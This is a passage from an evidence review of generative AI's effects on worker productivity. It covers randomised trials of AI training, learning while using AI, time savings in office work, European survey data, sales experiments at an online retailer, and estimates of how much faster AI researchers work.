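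LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports on a trial in which 58 physicians averaged 71% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. All 58 had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, so the trial shows the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians, but not the effect of the training. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, nevertheless attributes what is evidently the same gain to the course.

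### Experiments that isolate instruction

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam that involved spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, another could use a language model if they wished, and the third could use it after about ten minutes of training. This design separates the effect of access to AI from the effect of training.

Access to AI without training didn't improve results, and students who had it wrote shorter answers than those without AI. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points (roughly a third of a letter grade) higher than untrained students with access (p = 0.027). Training also raised the share who used the AI from 26% to 41%. Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mainly by getting more students to use the AI, but the estimates are imprecise. If the extra 15% of students accounted for the whole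 gain, each would have gained 0.27/0.15 = 1.8 grade points, or about two letter grades. That seems too large, so the training probably helped in other ways too, or its true effect is smaller than 0.27.

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,053 first-year business and economics students who received ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training did not cover how to use AI. Students then had 45 minutes to recommend how a university shop could sell more to alumni. ChatGPT raised their ratings by 0.86 points on a scale of 1 to 5, from 2.09 without it. Training didn't raise ratings, either alone or combined with ChatGPT.

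Training led students to explain more often why an idea should work and when it would fail, and it made their ideas more varied. But the raters followed a standard marketing rubric and gave lower marks to unusual solutions, so a different rubric might have favoured the trained students. The researchers also assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and there were only 13 classes, so differences between them could have affected the results.

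### Two kinds of training at Gap

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using AI among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All of them had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that works with office software. The researchers paired the employees and randomly assigned half of the 194 pairs to a standard programme and half to an experimental one.

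Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Pairs in the standard programme could use Copilot however they liked. Those in the experimental programme had to discuss the plan in an online meeting and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript.

Later, each employee worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and the environment. Before this task, the standard group learned Copilot's features and basic prompting. The experimental group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", or a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and practised refining requests.

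| | Standard programme | Experimental programme |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score of the plans (out of 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length of the plans | 740 words | 454 words |
| Employees who produced a response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score of the responses (out of 20) | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Responses with full marks | 61.8% | 77.0% |

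Pairs required to follow the procedure produced fewer and worse plans. Technical trouble was part of the problem, since 23 of the 62 experimental pairs with usable records couldn't meet online. But the 22 pairs that did follow the procedure averaged 12.5 points, compared with 17.2 for standard pairs with similar records. Farach and colleagues suggest that the meeting took time away from writing, and that Copilot had too little information about the company to draft a good plan from a conversation.

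Three weaknesses make the size of the difference uncertain:

- More experimental pairs failed to produce a plan, so the remaining pairs may not be comparable. Under extreme assumptions about which pairs dropped out, the difference in scores is between 3.3 and 7.0 points.
- GPT-4o-mini graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the difference from 5.0 to 3.3 points, though this may be too large a correction if longer plans really did contain more useful ideas.
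- All the standard pairs worked in the morning and all the experimental pairs in the afternoon. Tiredness alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.81 standard deviations, since time of day usually affects performance by 0.3 at most. But a network problem that afternoon could have done a lot of damage.

The evidence for the thought-partner training is much weaker. The main planned test compared average scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). However, 68% of the responses got full marks, which left little room for improvement. Human graders gave a sample of responses an average of 11.8 points, compared with the AI grader's 17.3, so a stricter grader might have found a difference.

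After seeing how many responses had full marks, Farach and colleagues compared the groups and found that a higher share of the thought-partner group's responses had full marks (p = 0.022). But fewer than half of that group had handed in a response, and those who did may have been the keenest. Of everyone assigned, 35% of the thought-partner group and 39% of the standard group produced a response with full marks. The frustrating first task, rather than the training, may have caused the extra dropouts, but the experiment can't separate the two.

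Both groups received training, so the study compared two courses rather than training with no training. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

### Consultants doing data science

Training might matter more when people use AI for work they couldn't otherwise do. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this with 573 BCG consultants in spring 2024. Most had little or no coding experience. One group got GPT-4 and about 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other got similar training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

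Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from three. One involved writing code to clean and combine data, another tested statistical understanding, and the third involved predicting football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong without human help. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gives the average distance between the consultants' scores and the data scientists':

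| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below | 14 points below |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below |

The consultants with ChatGPT did much better than those without it but did not match the data scientists overall. Those who already coded competently came within 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics. The coding scores give credit for each correct step. Only five of the 167 consultants who submitted code with ChatGPT got everything right, and none of those without it did. An employer would therefore still need someone who could find and fix the remaining errors.

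Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how likely it is to get three heads in a row. The ChatGPT group did no better on these questions than the other group, although it had done much better work on the earlier problems. Both groups had worked on the same problems, so both may have learned something from them.

Using ChatGPT also made consultants worse at judging what it could do. Both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven new problems. On the four it couldn't solve, such as picking the best move in tic-tac-toe, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 10 percentage points more confident that GPT-4 would succeed. These consultants had taken a short course in prompting and used ChatGPT for up to three hours, but they still hadn't learned where it fails.

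This design can't show whether the training improved scores, because no group had ChatGPT without training. The consultants might have made the entire 49-point gain in coding with ChatGPT alone, or they might have gained little from it without the training. The Procter & Gamble experiment has the same limitation, because participants who used AI received an hour of training first.

### Learning by using AI

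People can learn about a subject while using AI, and they can also learn how to use the AI. Whether they learn about the subject seems to depend on how much of the work they leave to the AI.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who had AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students were randomly assigned access to AI but apparently chose how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may simply have been keener to learn. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which could explain why they learned more on average.

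A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota also found that AI could help people learn. Students who had used AI early on did better later when they worked without it. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that AI had helped the students understand the governing law (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), by contrast, four weeks of occasional help from a chatbot did not lastingly improve participants' ability to spot false information. They judged items more accurately while talking to the chatbot, but their accuracy without it declined over the four weeks. Tiredness may explain part of the decline within each session. The chatbot was meant to persuade people of the right answer, which may have given them little practice at finding it themselves.

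There is less evidence that people get better at using AI through practice alone. Programmers in METR's first trial showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours with Cursor. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people had to see the correct answers afterwards to learn whether to trust an AI. Many workers rarely see them.

Bloom and Moore (2026) have registered a much larger study, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, with several quarters of data on sales and support staff at a technology company. It will examine whether gains come from workers improving or from less productive workers leaving. Both would look like learning in a simple comparison of average output over time.

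### What a course should teach

These experiments give little reason to make advice on wording prompts the main part of a course, even though it is easy to teach. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the consultants given a prompting overview did worst on the brand case. Chen and Bao's result is more encouraging for short training, but much of it may be due to more students using the AI.

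Teaching people to check the AI's answers has had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian high-school students solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. A randomly chosen group first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. These students accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%. Overall, they were no better at deciding when to follow the advice.

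The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials in which short texts reduced reliance on wrong advice. But a general warning can make people reject good answers without helping them recognise bad ones. In the time formula, this adds unnecessary repair without reducing escaped errors.

Practice at judging AI answers may work better than reading about how to judge them. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) examines a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, these pupils and others who hadn't attended used AI to solve science problems, with suggested prompts that were sometimes too vague.

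Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the vague prompts, compared with 67% for those who did not, but the groups did not clearly differ on the good prompts. After accepting a vague prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They also judged the AI's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. However, classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

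Even long courses don't prevent people from over-trusting AI. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases, but the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to a randomly chosen group. That group scored significantly lower than the group shown error-free suggestions, by 14 percentage points according to KAUST. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

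Workers also need to know which tasks to give to the AI. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), participants with AI did 17% better work on a document task and improved their completion time by 34%. On a data task, their work was 12% worse, with no clear time saving. The experiment tested access to AI, not training, but it shows how much a worker could gain by knowing which of the two tasks to do without AI. *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector* (Leigh and Wong, 2024) registered a comparison of Australian public servants with and without AI, which will also test access rather than training. The Australian Government concluded from its Copilot trial that staff needed both general training in prompting and training with examples from their agency.

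The same is true of choosing when to use AI within a task. At the end of the Minnesota trial, all the law students used AI to revise their memos. According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse.

The BCG consulting experiment gives a rough idea of how much time consultants could save by choosing better when to use AI. Using GPT-4 saves about 23 minutes on a job like the shoe task, but loses about 77 minutes on one like the brand case if a wrong recommendation wastes ten hours. If one job in five is like the brand case and the rest are like the shoe task, a consultant who uses GPT-4 for everything saves only 3 minutes per job on average. One who recognises half of the unsuitable jobs and does them without it saves almost 11 minutes.

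The strongest experimental support for teaching people where to use AI comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a study of 515 high-growth start-ups. All the firms received technical training and access to leading models, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

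Two groups of firms had AI tools and technical training, but only one group saw examples of where to use AI. The firms that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This is evidence that learning where to use AI is valuable. The largest revenue gains were among the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm may have gained much less. The results also may not apply to most employees, who can't reorganise a whole business as founders can.

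The evidence favours spending more of a course on choosing which tasks to give the AI and practising checking its output than on the wording of prompts, though none of these experiments compared the three directly. A sensible exercise would be for workers to try the AI on jobs they have already finished. They would know the right answers, so they could see where it fails and which of its errors they tend to miss.

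## From time saved on tasks to output on the job

Most of the experiments so far measured a single task or one kind of work, but a job contains many tasks, and AI helps with only some of them. Suppose an analyst spends 20% of a 40-hour week, or 8 hours, writing reports, and AI cuts the time per report by 40%. The analyst can write the same number of reports in 4.8 hours, which frees 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week.

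If the analyst fills the freed time with more of the same mix of work, total output rises by 0.08/0.92, or 8.7%. Even an AI that wrote perfect reports instantly would free only the 20% of time originally spent on them, so output could rise by at most 25%.

The gain shrinks further if the analyst spends some of the freed time on a longer break or on polishing slides that were already good enough. It also shrinks if a colleague has to fix faults in the reports. Suppose half the freed time goes into useful work and a colleague spends an hour a week on repairs:

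| | Hours per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports without AI | 8.0 | 20% |
| Time freed by AI | 3.2 | 8% |
| Freed time that goes into useful work | 1.6 | 4% |
| Colleague's repairs | −1.0 | −2.5% |
| Net gain for the employer | 0.6 | 1.5% |

The analyst can truthfully report a 40% saving on reports while the employer gains 1.5% of one person's week.

Other steps in the work can also limit the gain. Suppose a manager has to approve every report and has time for ten a week. If the analyst used to write eight and now writes twelve, the number of approved reports rises by 25% instead of 50%, and the queue grows by two reports every week. Something similar may have happened on GitHub, where Demirer and colleagues estimated 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

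### Email, meetings and documents

The largest experiment on ordinary office work covered 7,137 people at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, a randomly chosen half of them got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise email threads, draft replies and documents, and answer questions about meetings. The firms agreed to keep the two groups separate for six months. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, compared the two groups' activity in Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs:

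| | Average before | Effect of getting Copilot | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of email per week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours of email per week outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email threads replied to per week | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours in meetings per week | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |
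| Hours from start to completion of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

The last column is for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had been given it. Its figure of 3.6 hours depends on the assumption that Copilot had no effect on people who used it less often, and is too high if they also saved time. The 1.3 hours in the middle column, about 3% of a 40-hour week, don't depend on this assumption.

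People with Copilot replied to about as many email threads in less time, so they seem to have become more productive at email. But part of the saving may come from how the researchers measured email time. They counted gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as part of the same session. Someone who reads three emails in a row instead of one every ten minutes therefore appears to spend less time on email, even if each takes as long to read. Copilot users did group their email into fewer sessions. This gave regular users almost four more hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour, which may be valuable in itself.

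It isn't clear what people did with the time they saved. Regular users spent less than half an hour more per week in meetings and Word combined, and even that increase could be due to chance. Nearly a quarter of the time they saved on email was outside working hours, so it probably gave them more free time and their employer no extra output. Dillon and colleagues could not see the content of any work, so they don't know whether emails and documents got better or worse, or whether people missed something important by reading a summary.

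A worker can decide alone to skim an email thread, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Effects weren't clearly different for the half of the sample with more such colleagues, but even in that half, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a whole department gets the tool and reorganises its work.

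Use also varied by employer, with people who had Copilot using it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Where someone worked predicted their use better than how much time they had previously spent on email, meetings and documents. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, but Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the results.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

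If AI saves workers a lot of time, it might eventually change their pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) looked for such changes among 25,000 workers in Denmark, in occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours.

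A 3% saving is compatible with the large effects in experiments. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT cut writing time by about 40%. A worker who saved that much on three hours of writing in a 40-hour week, and nothing on other work, would save 3% of their total time.

The Danish result is good evidence that early chatbots had little effect on the labour market, but weaker evidence about productivity. An employee with a fixed salary and working week could produce 3% more without any change in recorded earnings or hours. The employer might keep the gain, or customers might get it through lower prices or better service. Dillon and colleagues point out that time savings like those they found could make workers eager to use AI even if their earnings hardly change.

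### What workers in the euro area report

In June 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) used its Consumer Expectations Survey to ask employees and self-employed people aged 18 to 64 about AI and their output. Meyer (2026) presents the bank's analysis in *AI, jobs and prices*. Among those who used AI at work, 56% said they completed more work and 47% said the quality improved, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). The two groups overlap because these were separate questions.

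Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports that users who completed no more work than before most often blamed the time needed to check and correct the AI's output. Others said that AI didn't suit their tasks or that they worried about keeping control. The answers support Feigh's argument about the burden of verification, but the survey didn't measure how long people spent checking.

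*AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, 2026), an earlier ECB analysis, examined how much time workers save with AI. The median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). However, only 48.8% of all workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the ECB economists put the saving across the whole workforce at about 3.8% of hours. The mean reported saving is probably higher than the median, because a small group claimed very large savings. But the reports may be too high, since people are poor at judging how much time AI saves them.

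Workers who used AI to write or debug code reported the largest savings, almost eight hours a week, but they made up only about 8% of the workforce. Averaged over all workers, that is less than 40 minutes a week each. Far more people used AI for writing or for looking up information, which saved them much less time.

Comparing the two analyses gives a rough idea of how often saved time becomes additional work. In the earlier analysis, 52% of workers used AI and 48.8% of all workers saved time with it, so about 94% of users saved time. In the June survey, only 56% of users completed more work. If the two groups of users are similar, at least 38% of users saved time without getting more done. Some of them may have produced better work instead, and others may have had no more work to do. The ECB economists stress that saved time raises productivity only if workers use it to produce more and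 employers can use the added capacity.

Firms' own reports are less positive than workers'. A study of euro area firms found no statistically significant difference in productivity between those that used AI and those that didn't, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). In technology sectors, however, firms that used AI were more likely to report higher productivity. That would fit with AI helping with a large share of the work in software companies and a small share elsewhere. But more productive firms may adopt AI sooner, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI raised productivity.

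### Work passed on to colleagues

A worker's estimate of time saved leaves out time that other people lose. BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time office workers in the United States in 2025, and about 40% said they had received "workslop", or AI output that only looks finished, in the past month. The survey's figure for the time needed to rework a piece of it was about two hours.

If each of those people received one piece a month, the average loss across all workers would be 0.8 hours, or 0.5% of a 160-hour month. With three pieces each, the loss would be 1.5%. Both are below the 3.8% of hours that European workers seem to save. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and surveys, but it suggests that workslop usually reduces the gain from AI without cancelling it.

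A team can lose time overall even when AI saves time for the person using it. Suppose AI saves the sender of a document half an hour, and each faulty document takes a colleague two hours to fix. The team loses time if more than one document in four is faulty. The sender still saves half an hour on every document and might never learn about the colleague's extra work.

The survey has serious limits as a measure of this loss. Respondents had to remember a whole month and guess how long each incident had taken. They also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and someone who dislikes AI may blame it for any bad report. People sent each other careless work long before chatbots, and the survey has no comparison to show how much AI added. It also didn't measure how much time the senders saved. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has an interest in the problem seeming large. A better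 test would randomly give AI to some teams and not others, then count the hours of everyone who handles the work.

### Sales instead of minutes

Some companies can measure the final result directly. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report on seven randomised experiments at a large international online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, the AI answered customers or wrote what they saw, instead of helping an employee. The experiments are useful here because they show how much better or more plentiful text is worth once it reaches a customer:

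| Use of AI | What customers got without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | Sales +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | Sales +2.9% |
| Adding product descriptions | The existing description, if any | Sales +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | Messages written by staff | Sales +1.6%, could be chance |
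| Rewriting titles of Google adverts | The sellers' own titles | Sales −4.5%, could be chance |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Outsourced workers, often using templates | Successful defences +15% |
| Translating live support chats | Support in English | Customer satisfaction +5.2% |

The retailer's own data team calculated the last two results and didn't report whether they could be chance.

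The chatbot had the largest effect partly because it did not replace an existing service. In another comparison, it performed about as well as human agents. Customers who had the chatbot, with a human agent available when needed, spent 11.5% more than customers who had only human agents, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p < 0.1). A company that already has good customer service should therefore expect a smaller gain than 16.3%.

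With the marketing messages, a huge increase in text led to only a small increase in buyers. Customers in the comparison group received about 2,000 different messages written by staff, while the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million versions, more than a thousand times as many. The share of customers who bought something rose by 3%, from a very low level. Only about 40% of customers in the AI group received an AI-written message, so the effect of receiving one may be two and a half times as large, but it would still be tiny compared with the increase in text.

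If the AI had misled customers into buying the wrong products, more of them would probably have returned their purchases. Fang and colleagues found no increase in returns and no fall in ratings in the four experiments where they could check. Returns fell by 3.9% with AI product descriptions and by 11.4% with AI marketing messages. This is some evidence that the sales gains didn't come from uncaught AI errors, although many dissatisfied customers never return a product or leave a rating.

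The experiments didn't measure working hours or subtract the cost of building and running the AI, so higher sales may not mean higher productivity. Most lasted only days or weeks, so some customers may have bought sooner without buying more over the year. Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses of AI that raised sales were together worth about $5 per customer per year. One of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two others consulted for it.

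### Eight times as much code

Researchers at AI companies have some of the strongest AI tools and program a lot, so one might expect them to gain more than most workers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates what this means for their research output.

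The starting point is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. The other work includes thinking, planning experiments and discussing results. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

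The formula gives less than eight because each additional piece of code adds less when the rest of the work stays the same. A researcher with eight times as much code can run more analyses, but still has to decide which questions are worth asking and what the answers mean. If every project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, total output and code output could each at most double, even with instant coding, because the other work used to fill half the week. Code output rose eightfold, so researchers must be using much more code per project than before.

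Kwa finds that the result hardly changes if code is somewhat easier or harder to substitute for other work than the formula assumes. It depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be:

| Assumption | Research output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
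| The same, and AI code needs 1.83 times as many lines | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

The 1.83 figure comes from METR's first trial with programmers and is very uncertain, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa also mentions code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Such code counts fully in the eightfold increase but may add little to the research.

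Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggests that wordier code and code of very low value could reduce the real increase from eight times to about 2.5. The simple formula would then give 2.5^0.5, or roughly 1.6 times as much research. But all these figures would be too low if AI also helps with the other half of the work. If it made that half 1.3 times as productive, the first estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

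The estimates infer research output from the amount of code, assuming among other things that researchers divide their time sensibly. Nobody has counted the research output itself. Kwa notes that researchers may write too much code simply because it has become more fun.

The company's overall progress increases even less than its researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that the speed of progress is proportional to researchers' output to the power of 0.55. If researchers produce 2.8 times as much with the same computing power, progress is about 1.8 times as fast. This would be compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, although its contributors merged several times as much code as before.
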